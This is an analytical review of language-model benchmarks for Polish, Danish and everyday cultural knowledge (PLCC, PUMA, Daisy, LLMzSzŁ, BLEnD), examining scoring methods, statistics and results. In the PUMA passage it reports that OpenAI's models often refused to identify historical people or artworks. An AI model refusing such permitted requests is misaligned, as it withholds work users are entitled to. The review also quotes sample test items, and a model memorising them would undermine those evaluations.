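Suppose *r* is 3% and *a* is 2%. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 59.0%, because the two kinds of error partly offset each other. A model that is right 95% of the time scores about 92%, because it gives more correct replies that can be rejected and fewer wrong ones that can be accepted. The error rates can also differ between models. A model that writes a paragraph is more likely to use both accepted and forbidden words than one that gives a short answer.

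The instruction to answer briefly should reduce both errors, but it means the test partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Dadas and colleagues don't report how often their scorer is wrong, although researchers have since measured scoring errors for Persian replies to BLEnD.

*PUMA* gives some idea of how often the first draft of a task needs fixing. After writing 900 tasks, Dadas and colleagues ran leading models on them and read the replies to look for problems. They then replaced 28 tasks and made major changes to 57 more, such as rewriting the question or its rules. These 85 tasks were about 9% of the total, and some of the problems had nothing to do with the rules. The 2025 paper doesn't describe a similar review of the PLCC questions, so a few of them may well still have faulty rules.

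### What the rules do to the questions

The rules also limit the open questions to ones whose answers refer to something specific, such as a person, date, number, place or set phrase. "How many dishes does a traditional Polish Christmas Eve supper have?" works well because the answer is twelve, and the condition can accept both the word and the numeral. "Why does the family lay an extra place at the table?" is harder to score. Some Poles will say the place is for an unexpected guest, and others that it is for relatives who have died. A condition that required the word "guest" would accept only the first explanation.

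Manners are harder still. Polish speakers address strangers and many colleagues as *pan* or *pani* ("sir" or "madam"), and when two people may drop this depends on their ages, their positions and who suggests it. A good answer would be a short explanation with several conditions, which can't be checked against a list of words. In *PUMA*, Dadas and colleagues accept that rule-based scoring limits which kinds of task they can include, especially very open-ended ones. PLCC's culture and tradition category covers everyday customs, but the format favours questions about what a custom is called or when it takes place over questions about what it means to people.

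A closed question could list several explanations for the extra place and ask for the usual one, but its author would still have to decide which explanation that is.

Written rules seem to work better for scoring grammar than for scoring tradition. Dictionaries and grammar books settle most grammar questions, and the answers don't vary from one family to the next. Schools already test grammar this way, and *LLMzSzŁ*, a benchmark of Polish national examinations, shows how much test material of this kind exists (*LLMzSzŁ* (2025)).

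But the scorer's usual text preparation can remove the feature a question tests. If a question asks for the genitive plural of *ręka* ("hand"), the answer is *rąk*, but lemmatisation turns that back into *ręka*, so a model could pass by repeating the word in the question. Authors can switch lemmatisation off for such cases. Questions about capital letters need a regex condition because normalisation puts everything in lower case.

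The answers to grammar questions can change too. Under spelling rules that took effect in January 2026, Poles capitalize the names of city residents, such as *Warszawianin*. An older question on this point would now have the wrong answer in its key.

A bigger limitation is that the scorer ignores the grammar of the reply itself. Dadas and colleagues give the example of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, answering a question about how to avoid colds and flu. It invented a word for vaccination, recommended being vaccinated against "comb", and switched to English at the end. A model that wrote like this could still get full marks in any category if its reply contained the required words.

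So the grammar category mainly tests whether a model can state and apply rules, and models can do much better on tests of usage. *BLiMPPI* (2026) uses minimal pairs, nearly identical sentences of which only one is grammatical, and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. The pairs test polarity items, words like the English "ever" that are natural in a question or a negative sentence but not in most plain statements. Llama 3.1 8B passed 94.9% of the harder Polish pairs, but answered only 29% of PLCC's grammar questions correctly. Choosing between two sentences is easier, since guessing is right half the time, and polarity items are a small part of grammar. Still, a model can follow a rule of Polish without being able to explain it, as most native speakers do.

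Vocabulary is in between. A question about what a word means can be answered correctly in many ways, as can one about the meaning of "carry coals to Newcastle". The Polish equivalent of that idiom is *wozić drwa do lasu*, "to cart firewood to the forest". A question writer can avoid this problem by giving the meaning and asking for the idiom, or by leaving out the idiom's last word. Both versions are easy to mark, but a model could complete the phrase from memory without understanding it.

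### Results at the end of 2024

Dadas and colleagues tested more than 30 models in the versions available at the end of 2024. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them.

| Model | History | Geography | Culture and tradition | Art and entertainment | Grammar | Vocabulary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Exp-1206 | 88 | 86 | 90 | 83 | 69 | 82 | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91 | 85 | 87 | 77 | 79 | 77 | 82.7 |
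| GPT-4o | 84 | 86 | 89 | 82 | 67 | 80 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 79 | 73 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 69.2 |
| Bielik 2.3 | 76 | 68 | 61 | 58 | 49 | 61 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73 | 74 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 43 | 60.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 54 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 45 | 36 | 39.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 27 | 9 | 22 | 27 | 16 | 21.8 |

The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them reliably. Google's experimental Gemini model answered two more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ten more than GPT-4o, but each score has a sampling margin of about 3 points, or 18 questions, either way. The gap of nearly 14 points between Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, the best model with freely downloadable weights, is much too large to be due to chance. It surprised the researchers less than it might have surprised readers of English benchmarks, where the best open models seemed nearly as good as the commercial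 ones.

Qwen 2.5 models usually did well on earlier Polish benchmarks, which relied heavily on classification tasks and translated English datasets. On this benchmark, however, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 39.2%, with only 25% on art and entertainment.

Bielik's result drew the most attention to Polish models. Bielik is a family of models from SpeakLeash, a Polish open-science project. Version 2.3 has only 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), but it scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion.

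The lead is 13 questions, and a paired test shows how little that is. If *b* is the number of questions that only Bielik got right and *c* the number that only Llama got right, the test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

A value of 1.96 or more is the usual standard for ruling out chance. With *b* − *c* equal to 13, the two models reach it only if they differed on 43 questions or fewer. The category scores show that they differed on at least 41, including 18 in vocabulary and 8 in grammar. The true number is almost certainly far higher, because one model's wins within a category cancel out the other's when the scores are compared, so the two-point lead could easily be luck.

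Bielik's lead comes entirely from vocabulary, where the 18-point gap is unlikely to be chance. Llama was ahead by five questions in the other five categories combined. On the four categories about Poland, the two models were nearly level, at 65.8% for Bielik and 65.0% for Llama, which is still impressive for Bielik given that it has about a thirty-seventh of Llama's parameters.

SpeakLeash built Bielik 2.3 by enlarging Mistral 7B, a French model, and training it further on Polish text. The table shows that the total rose by 40 points, with gains of 52 in culture and tradition, 46 in history and 45 in vocabulary, but only 22 in grammar. Some of the improvement may come from the larger size, but Polish history and idioms appear in Polish text much more often than explanations of Polish grammar, which would explain why grammar improved less.

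The kind of training also matters. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), from another Polish model project, used PLCC to compare models at different stages of adaptation. It concludes that training on example instructions in Polish works only if the model has already learned from enough ordinary Polish text. A few thousand good examples of how to answer can't make up for missing knowledge.

### Close to the ceiling

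In early 2025, Dadas and colleagues could reasonably say that models had considerable room for improvement on the test. The best models have since made most of that improvement. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a technical report on a later Bielik, lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 95.8%, or 25 mistakes in 600 questions. Codesota's *PLCC* page, a third-party registry, lists that model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 97%, with 100% on both geography and culture and 98% on history. Stronger models have come out since.

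If these figures are right, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 18 questions, 16 of them in art, grammar or vocabulary. An earlier Google model had a similar weakness in the Polish language. Codesota's *Gemini-2.5-Pro-Preview-06-05* page lists an overall score of 92.2%, with 98% on geography and 96% on culture. The overall score and the scores in the other subjects imply an average of about 88% for grammar and vocabulary.

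A score of 97% also means the scorer wrongly rejected at most about 3% of that model's replies, so such errors are rare, at least for a capable model that follows instructions. The score puts no limit on how many wrong replies the scorer may have accepted from weaker models.

Some of the last 18 mistakes may be due to faulty questions rather than the model. Reviewers of SimpleQA found faults in 2.8% of its questions, and the same rate would mean about 17 faulty questions in PLCC. Contamination could also have raised scores, and the 2025 paper doesn't check for it. Either way, the test is now of little use for ranking the strongest models, because their scores differ by only a handful of questions.

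The benchmark still separates weaker models, and newer models do not always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.0%, well below the 82.7% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a year earlier. GPT-5.1 scored 77.8% with its default reasoning setting, while Codesota lists the older GPT-5 at 89.5%. At that default setting, GPT-5.1 does little or no reasoning before it answers, which probably explains much of the drop.

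Bielik's score rose from 65.5% in version 2.6 to 71.8% in version 3.0, but its gap to the best model grew from 21 points at the end of 2024 to 24 points. Grammar was still a weak point for version 2.6, which scored 55% in that category according to Codesota's *Bielik-2.6* page, compared with an average of about 68% in the others.

The version 3 report also says that Bielik ranks first among all open models on PLCC. That conflicts with the team's earlier *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which lists DeepSeek-R1, also an open model, at 76.0%. A fairer claim would be that Bielik does very well for its size. Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland's Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026) reports that the latest version, 3.1, still has 11 billion parameters but supports 56 languages and lets users switch its reasoning on and off.

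*PUMA* shows that similar rules can still produce a difficult test when the questions involve more than text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% on images about Polish history and culture, 83% on contemporary life and 85% on geography and the environment. It scored 56% on non-speech sounds and music, the highest of any model. The full set of questions is private, so contamination should be less of a problem than for a public test.

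Another weakness of scoring by rules is that a refusal gets the same zero as a wrong answer, even if the model knows the answer. On the image questions, OpenAI's models often refused to identify people or works of art, even historical ones. Dadas and colleagues think these refusals partly explain why OpenAI's models did worse on the knowledge categories.

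## Daisy and Polish school examinations: questions from official sources

The Polish benchmark's researchers wrote all 600 questions, so they also decided what a model ought to know about Poland. Two other benchmarks leave more of that decision to official bodies. Daisy takes its subjects from a list of great Danish works published by the Danish culture ministry in 2006, and *LLMzSzŁ* takes both questions and answers from Poland's national examinations.

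### How Denmark chose its canon

Denmark's culture minister, Brian Mikkelsen, announced the plan for a canon in December 2004 and in April 2005 appointed seven committees, each with five members who were artists or experts in the field. According to Kulturministeriet's *Kulturkanon* (2006), the ministry's presentation of the results, each committee had to name 12 works that nobody describing Danish culture could leave out. The music committee made two lists, one popular and one classical, and the committee chairs added one for children, for a total of 108 works. The oldest is the Sun Chariot, a Bronze Age sculpture about 3,500 years old.

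The committees didn't claim that their choices were the only right ones. The visual arts committee agreed on only seven works, so each of its five members picked one more. Jørn Lund, who chaired the project, wrote that 35 other people could have chosen differently, though probably along the same main lines, and that some of the omissions had made him furious. A student essay by McCole, in *Something rotten in the state of Denmark*, notes that the design list omits Hans Wegner's furniture and the Egg Chair, one of the best-known Danish designs.

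The public dispute was mostly about politics. Reestorff (2007), in *Kulturpolitiske kanonkugler*, reports that Mikkelsen told his party's conference that the canon was part of a cultural struggle against left-leaning intellectuals and Muslim citizens. Several committee members threatened to resign. Mikkelsen then expressed regret, though his wording left unclear whether he regretted his speech or the reaction to it, and said that the canon belonged to the committees, not the ministry. When the lists came out in January 2006, opposition parties complained that they included so few women. Reestorff accepts that politicians may not have picked the works, but argues that the decision to have a canon at all was political. Rosengaard and Øland (2018), in *The cultural policy of canons and the role of intellectuals*, found that the political case for this canon and two later ones set native Danes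 against non-native ones.

Nielsen, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), who built Daisy at the University of Southern Denmark, call the 2006 canon the definitive reference for Danish heritage. They also argue that because the canon has an established role in Danish education, their questions test real cultural competence rather than obscure trivia. These claims are hard to reconcile with Sørensen's report in *A New Danish Literary Canon for Upper Secondary Education* (2026) that nobody has revised the canon and that it is no longer an active force in Danish cultural life.

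Official choices also change. One Daisy question asks who wrote *Ditte Menneskebarn*, a novel by Martin Andersen Nexø. In 2025 a committee drew up a new literature canon for upper secondary schools, and Nexø was on it only because the education minister had him put back. The method of selection can also change the kind of canon produced. The Copenhagen Post's *It's official* (2016) reports that a nationwide survey held by another culture minister in 2016 produced a list of ten values, including equality, freedom and *hygge*, the Danish idea of cosiness.

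Nielsen and colleagues are more careful when they discuss limitations, and say that Daisy measures knowledge of one contestable canon, not of Danish culture as a whole. Mikkelsen (2006) made a similar point when a member of parliament asked about famous monuments missing from the lists, replying that the chosen works were "ikke en facitliste" ("not an answer key"). Daisy doesn't quite use the works as an answer key, since it takes only its subjects from the canon and gets the answers from Wikipedia.

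### From Wikipedia pages to 741 questions

Nielsen and colleagues gave the Wikipedia page for each work to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and asked it for five questions with answers. They left out the children's canon and a few works whose pages were missing or incomplete. Some entries in the canon group several works, such as one made up of four revue numbers, and each work in these groups got its own questions. At five questions a page, 741 question-answer pairs would need at least 149 pages.

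The instructions to Gemma would meet most of the conditions for a fixed answer key, since answers had to be short, with no commas, alternatives or explanation. The prompt gives "Who inspired Asger Jorn to paint *Stalingrad*?" as an example of a bad question, because the answer involves Picasso, a friend's account of the battle and Jorn's own thoughts about history. These rules make the replies easy to score, but they also leave out much of what the canon was for. Each committee wrote a text explaining why its works mattered, whereas Daisy's questions are mostly about who made a work, when, where or how large it is. One type of question is about the number of notes in a piece of music.

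The paper describes the questions as a random sample from each page, with a mix of central and peripheral facts. But the prompt has no step that would produce such a mix. Its instructions are to write questions that are as diverse and relevant as possible and, in two places, to concentrate on what is most fundamental. Any peripheral questions are there by chance. Labelling the questions as central or peripheral would be useful, because a model that can't name the designer of the Panton chair has a bigger gap in its knowledge than one that can't give the size of a painting.

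People then checked that each pair was correct and made sense without the Wikipedia page, removing some pairs and rewriting others. At least one unclear question seems to have got through. It asks when "Vor Frue Kirke" (the Church of Our Lady) was built, but several Danish towns have a church with that name. One model answered 1829, the year Copenhagen's present church opened, while others gave medieval dates.

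*DaKultur*, an earlier Danish study, had 63 people write their own questions and accept or reject the models' answers. Nielsen and colleagues decided against this approach for Daisy because they think questions such as "What do Danes order at a café?" invite stereotypes. They also decided against using Denmark's citizenship test, because its questions and answers are widely available online and because it tests what the state requires of new citizens. Daisy only partly avoids the problem of answers being online. Its questions were new, but the researchers think it very likely that the models had trained on Danish Wikipedia.

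### What a word-overlap score of 0.27 means

Daisy doesn't simply mark replies right or wrong. It gives partial credit for each reply according to how many words it shares with the stored answer, after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. *Precision* is the share of the reply's words that are in the stored answer, and *recall* is the share of the stored answer's words that are in the reply. F1 combines the two:

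F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the stored answer is "1843" and the model writes "It opened in 1843", only one of the reply's four words matches, so precision is 0.25. Recall is 1, because the reply contains the whole stored answer. F1 is then 2 × 0.25 × 1 / 1.25, or 0.4, although the reply is correct.

The second measure, BLEU, comes from machine translation. It counts matching runs of one to four words and penalises replies that are too short. A two-word name has no runs of three or four words to match, so a perfect answer can score well below 1, even with the smoothing that Nielsen and colleagues apply for short replies. This makes F1 easier to interpret here.

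Llama 3.3 70B did best of the five open models tested, with an F1 of 0.268 and a BLEU of 0.166. GPT-OSS 120B had an F1 of 0.211, Mistral Small 3.1 had 0.202 and Gemma 3 had 0.193. GPT-OSS 20B came last with 0.112, partly because the researchers discarded its answer whenever its reasoning ran past 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Gemma 3 came fourth on questions it had generated, so there is no sign that generating them gave it an advantage.

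Nielsen and colleagues conclude that the models know little about Danish culture, but Llama's average F1 of 0.268 could correspond to different shares of correct answers. It would mean that Llama got 27% of the questions right if correct replies always matched the stored answer exactly and wrong ones shared no words with it. If every correct reply were instead as wordy as "It opened in 1843", the same average would mean that Llama got 67% right.

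The paper limits the length of replies only through its prompt, which asks for just the direct answer, in Danish, and specifies units for heights, weights and sizes. Of the 59 replies printed in the paper, only four are full sentences, and three of those answer a question about the purpose of the Finger Plan, a plan for the growth of Copenhagen. These examples may not be typical, but they suggest that wordiness explains only a small part of the low scores.

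Names may be a bigger problem. The instructions for writing the questions required full names, and gave "Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig" as the correct form for the country's best-known hymn writer. But models are instructed to answer with the form usual in Danish texts, "N.F.S. Grundtvig". Unless a checker shortened the stored answer, a model that follows its instructions loses most of the credit. The table compares this reply with others.

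| Stored answer | Reply | Correct? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | It opened in 1843 | Yes | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Nikolaj Frederik Severin Grundtvig | N.F.S. Grundtvig | Yes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.33 |
| Verner Panton | Hanna Panton | No | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 1997 | 1998 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial credit depends on how many whole words match, not on how close a reply is to the truth. GPT-OSS 20B named "Hanna Panton", an invented person, as the designer of the Panton chair, and this reply earns more credit than either of the correct ones. The last row shows a near miss. Trains began crossing the Great Belt, the strait between the islands of Zealand and Funen, in 1997 and cars in 1998, and three of the five models answered 1998 when asked about the railway.

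The errors in both directions partly cancel out, and the printed replies include many plain mistakes, so the researchers are probably right that these models knew little about the canon. One of the explanations they offer, that safety training may have made the models cautious and general in their answers, is less convincing because most of the wrong replies confidently name a particular person or year.

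In a later paper, *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) instead used exact match to test models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their own Mimir v1.5 had the best score on Daisy, 12.3%. It has only 1.8 billion parameters but was trained on a lot of Danish material, including tasks made from a Danish encyclopedia. Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, scored 10.8%. The sampling margin is about 2.4 points either way, so Mimir's lead could be due to chance, although its score is impressive for its size. These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores, since exact match gives no credit for "N.F.S. Grundtvig" if the stored answer is his full name.

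Neither paper tested a leading commercial model, so the low scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Nielsen and colleagues also didn't give the questions to any Danes.

### Examinations come with pupils' results

*LLMzSzŁ* is short for a Polish phrase meaning "LLMs behind the school desk". Its nearly 19,000 questions come from the Central Examination Board, which sets Poland's national school and vocational exams. Each question has four options, and the one the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

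Exams have advantages over questions that researchers write by hand. Education experts write the exams, and the board publishes an official answer key. Exams are also dated, so researchers can limit a test to those published after a model's release, which greatly reduces the risk of contamination. And because pupils have taken the exams, researchers can compare the models' results with theirs.

Official keys can still be wrong. The researchers looked for questions where a model gave the official answer a very low probability, and found an error in a 2018 exam on motor vehicle maintenance. The question was about which customers a loyalty programme should be limited to. The key listed "insolvent", but the correct answer was "strategic".

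Mistral Large scored highest in the original tests, with 67.2%, just ahead of Llama 3.1 70B with 66.6%. Bielik 11B scored 57.5%, nine points behind Llama. It had done about as well as a much larger Llama on the handwritten Polish benchmark, which suggests that the exams depend less on knowledge of Poland. This is because of the choice of subjects. The researchers kept only subjects with plenty of multiple-choice questions that have one correct answer, and removed questions that need a picture or chart. This left mathematics, science, Polish and vocational subjects such as forestry and metalwork, but no history.

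The Polish exam for eighth-graders is closer to a test of culture. Bielik did best on it of the four models compared with pupils, averaging 72.1%, against 62.8% for Llama and 61.8% for Mistral. Pupils averaged 61.6%, but their marks also cover open questions that the models didn't have to answer.

### Did the models find the same exams hard?

Pupils' results offer a better measure of difficulty than the labels in BertaQA, which record what a quiz writer expected people to find hard, or those in MSQA, which depend on how models did. Ideally, the share of pupils who answered each question correctly would be available, to check whether models missed the same questions. *LLMzSzŁ* has only yearly averages for school exams and pass rates for vocational ones, so it measures the correlation between a model's scores and the human results from year to year. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two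 rose and fell together perfectly, and −1 that they moved in opposite directions.

| Examination | Mistral Large | Llama 3.1 70B | Bielik 11B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior high school | 0.93 | −0.13 | −0.44 | −0.70 |
| Eighth grade | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.85 | −0.48 |
| High school | −0.29 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.47 |
| Agriculture and forestry | 0.05 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.73 |
| Mechanics, mining and metallurgy | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

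The researchers cite the correlations of 0.93 and 0.85 as signs that models could check the difficulty of future exams. But 11 of the 20 correlations are negative, including all four for high school. The 0.93 is based on five years of mathematics exams and comes entirely from 2018, when pupils and Mistral both did well, and 2019, when both did badly. In the three earlier years, Mistral's best year was the pupils' worst. Among 20 correlations, one this strong could easily occur by chance.

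In high-school physics, too, the models' scores don't follow the pupils'. The models' average fell from 72% in 2016 to 36% in 2019, while the pupils' average went from 41% to 42%. The researchers nevertheless link the models' drop to weaker results among pupils. Some models' scores also change so much between years that each exam can't have had many usable questions. Bielik, for example, scored 4% on biology in 2015 and 87% in 2017. Showing whether models and pupils find the same questions hard would require results for individual questions, which this comparison doesn't use.

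### Exams in other countries, and what they leave out

Other exam-based benchmarks cover more of a country's culture. CLIcK, from 2024, has about 2,000 questions from official Korean exams and textbooks, covering the Korean language and subjects such as history, law, tradition and popular culture. INCLUDE, also from 2024, draws on local school, university and professional exams in 44 languages. It separates questions that need regional knowledge from those that have the same answer everywhere. The same distinction would improve *LLMzSzŁ*, because a right answer in physics doesn't show knowledge of Poland.

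A school exam can cover only what is on the curriculum, and people learn much of their culture elsewhere. Polish children learn at home what to eat on Christmas Eve, and from friends which jokes are funny and which songs everyone knows. Later, they learn from their mistakes when to stop calling a colleague *pan* or *pani*. *LLMzSzŁ* leaves out informal language and ordinary conversation, as its researchers acknowledge. The Danish canon has a similar gap. Nielsen and colleagues list cuisine among its fields, but none of the nine lists is about food, so a model could get full marks on Daisy without knowing what Danes eat for lunch.

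## BLEnD: everyday customs with answers decided by vote

The questions in *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) are about everyday habits that canons and school exams tend to leave out, such as what small children eat as a snack and what time people leave work. There is no official record of the answers, so the researchers asked people from each country and counted votes. *BLEnD* covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, and *SemEval-2026 Task 7* has since added 17 more pairs of language and culture.

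### From 500 templates to 52,557 items

At least two native speakers from each country wrote 10 to 15 questions in each of six categories: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. Under the guidelines, they had to avoid factual questions, yes-or-no questions and stereotypical topics, such as who is more responsible for looking after children. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country. They turned the rest into 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?", and replaced "your country" with each country's name.

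Every country gets the same questions, so scores are easier to compare between countries than scores from separate national tests. But some questions don't fit every country. Branco and colleagues found one about the main dish at Thanksgiving in China, where people don't celebrate it. Annotators could mark such questions as not applicable. The filter had also removed questions about things that exist in only one country, though these are often what people there think of as their culture.

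BLEnD has 500 short-answer questions in a local language for each of the 16 countries, and another 500 in English for each of the 14 where English isn't the local language. That makes 30 sets, or 15,000 questions. The other 37,557 items are multiple-choice questions, all in English. Some later papers get these figures wrong. *Simorgh at SemEval-2026 task 7* (2026), for example, gives the number of languages as 30, probably by counting the sets.

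The benchmark is less varied than its total of 52,557 suggests, because everything comes from the same 500 templates and a multiple-choice question can appear many times with different options. This repetition also changes the balance of topics. Holidays and leisure account for 18% of the short-answer questions (92 of 500) but 58% of the multiple-choice items about Iran (2,135 of 3,699). A model's multiple-choice score for Iran therefore depends heavily on how well it answers questions about Iranian holidays and leisure.

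The researchers put each question to about five annotators, who had to write short answers without using a search engine or an AI model. Each annotator could give up to three answers, and the researchers told them that no answer was correct or incorrect. One or two reviewers per country then removed answers that made no sense, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and translated everything into English.

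The panels differed a lot between countries. For eight countries, the researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each of these panels had between 40 people (Indonesia) and 119 (the United Kingdom), who divided the questions among themselves. The researchers couldn't find enough people on Prolific for the other eight countries, so they recruited five annotators directly for each. The five Ethiopians were all men under 40, and four of them had master's degrees. The five from Assam, a state in India, were all women. Annotators were supposed to have lived in the country for more than half their lives, but three of the five North Koreans had not, and none of the five was under 40.

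### Why there is no fact to look up

Most of the questions call for generics, which are generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "British people like fish and chips". Generics don't specify how many exceptions they allow, so even a perfect survey of British eating habits might not settle which street food British people like. The question could be about what they buy most often, what they enjoy most or what is most typical of the country.

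BLEnD's British annotators split evenly on this question, with two votes each for kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips. They all named Christmas as the holiday when families tend to reunite. All five South Korean annotators answered the holiday question with both the harvest festival Chuseok and the Lunar New Year. People can therefore agree completely and still not give the single answer that a simple key requires.

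On average, the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of 5. South Korea had the highest average, 3.50, and Northern Nigeria the lowest, 2.78. Averaged over the countries, agreement was lowest on food, at 3.02, and highest on sport, at 3.30. These figures probably overstate how much people agree, because a person who gave three answers cast a vote for each. Two people who both mention tacos may not both think tacos are the best answer.

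Still, the answers reflect more than personal opinion. Myung and colleagues compared the words in answers from different countries and found the most overlap between Indonesia and West Java (one of its provinces), the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. One would expect this pattern if the annotators were describing customs they share with their neighbours or with people who speak the same language.

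### Two definitions of a correct answer

A short answer is correct if it contains any answer that an annotator gave, even if only one person gave it. In a multiple-choice question, only the answer with the most votes is correct.

When asked what street food Americans like, four American annotators said hot dogs, one said hamburgers and one said tacos. A model that answers "tacos" gets a point in BLEnD's short-answer test. In the multiple-choice test, the correct option is hot dogs, and the wrong options come from other countries' answers. The researchers excluded any that resembled an answer from the country in question, so tacos can't be a wrong option here, even though all five Mexican annotators named them as Mexican street food. If the researchers ran out of options, they had GPT-4 write more.

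This keeps models from losing points for a reasonable minority answer, but it also means the multiple-choice test mostly measures whether a model can tell one country's customs from another's. For example, a model can pick hot dogs over kebabs and churros without knowing whether Americans prefer hot dogs to hamburgers.

The short-answer rule is more lenient for some countries than for others. American annotators gave an average of 4.38 different answers per question and Ethiopians only 2.55, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. But this doesn't explain most of the difference in scores. Models did badly on Assam, which had the most answers per question (4.65), while the best models did well on South Korea, which had only 2.83.

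The multiple-choice questions are also easier because the researchers dropped any question that didn't apply to one of the countries, or for which every answer in a country had only one vote. Many of the questions on which people disagreed most are therefore only in the short-answer test.

### How much five people can establish

Suppose that 60% of a population would give answer A to a question and 40% would give answer B. If five people chosen at random give one answer each, A wins when at least three of them choose it. The probability is

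10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The panel would therefore choose the less popular answer about 32% of the time. A panel of 25 would choose the more popular one about 85% of the time. Five people are enough when nearly everyone agrees, since an answer that 90% of the population would give wins 99% of the time. But the researchers see only the votes. If three out of five people give the same answer, the standard 95% confidence interval for that answer's share of the population runs from about 15% to 95%.

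Chance affects the short-answer key too. If 10% of people would give a certain answer, a panel of five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them, and a model that gives that answer gets credit only if it does. With 25 people, the chance rises to 93%. A larger panel would make the key fairer but also make the test easier, because the key would accept more answers.

All these figures are valid only for a random sample of the population, which BLEnD doesn't have. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators for a country sometimes came from the same area, and that most of the language experts who helped build the benchmark were academics with good English. Asking 25 young Ethiopian men with degrees instead of five would give a more precise picture of that group's views, but not of Ethiopians' views in general.

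### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists have long had the same problem, because they often ask people questions they can't answer themselves. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) worked out how to estimate both the answers and each person's knowledge using only the pattern of agreement among responses. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares this to working out the answer key to a test while grading the people who took it.

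The idea is that people who know a subject well tend to give the same answers, while people who are guessing agree only by chance. For example, tennis players should agree with each other about the rules of tennis more than non-players do.

The theory assumes that everyone belongs to one culture, so each question has the same correct answer for all of them. It also assumes that they answer independently and that each person has a fixed competence, *D*, the probability of knowing the answer to any of the questions. Someone who doesn't know the answer guesses among *L* options.

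Two people, *i* and *j*, will then match on a question with probability

*M* = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ + (1 − *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ)/*L*

The first term is the chance that both know the answer, and the second covers matches that involve a guess. Solving for the product of their competences gives

*D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

This has the same form as the correction for guessing on BertaQA, but it uses the share of questions on which two people agree instead of the share that one person got right. One pair isn't enough to work out each person's competence, but three people form three pairs. Suppose the products of their competences are 0.56 for Ana and Ben, 0.40 for Ana and Carl, and 0.35 for Ben and Carl. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Ana's competence, 0.64, so her competence is 0.8. Ben's is then 0.7 and Carl's is 0.5. With more people there are more equations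 than unknowns, and a computer finds the values that fit best.

The final step estimates the answer key, giving more weight to people with higher competence. On a true-or-false question, an answer from someone with competence *D* multiplies the odds in its favour by (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*). This factor is 9 for Ana, about 5.7 for Ben and 3 for Carl. If Ana says "true" and the other two say "false", the odds are 17 to 9 in favour of "false". In one of Romney and colleagues' examples, the most competent of four students disagrees with the other three, and the result is almost exactly a tie.

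They tested the method on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from agreement among the students correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real key, and the estimated key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. When estimated from only four of the students, the key was right on 37.

With answers from all 41 students, the method made only one mistake, on a question about the film *Spartacus*. Most of the students wrongly believed that its star was called Burton, so the method gave the same wrong answer. It measures what a group believes, which is a problem for questions of fact but much less of one for customs. If everyone in a country believes that families reunite at Christmas, they probably do.

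### When there is no shared answer

The most important assumption for BLEnD is that respondents share a single culture, and Romney and colleagues show how to check it. If it holds, differences in respondents' competence should explain most of the pattern of agreement between them. A factor analysis should then find one factor several times as large as the next, with positive values for every respondent.

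Romney and colleagues applied this check to Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. For answers about whether each disease was contagious, one factor explained 69% of the variation and the next only 8%. The average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with high confidence. Weller also asked whether each disease needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, a traditional distinction. For those answers, the two largest factors explained 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the larger one. Romney and colleagues concluded that the group didn't share a coherent set of beliefs about these remedies.

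All 24 people agreed that measles is contagious, but 13 of the 23 who answered the question about its remedy said it didn't need a cold one. A simple vote would have hidden this difference in agreement, because 13 votes would be enough to put that answer in the key.

Some BLEnD questions look like the hot and cold remedies. Four annotators from Northern Nigeria said families reunite at the Muslim holiday of Eid, and three said Christmas. Indonesian annotators split the same way. The multiple-choice rule makes Eid the correct answer in both places. That is reasonable as a description of the majority, but a family that gathers at Christmas isn't wrong about its own culture. The basic consensus model has the same weakness, since it would treat a Christian who kept disagreeing with Muslim neighbours as less knowledgeable.

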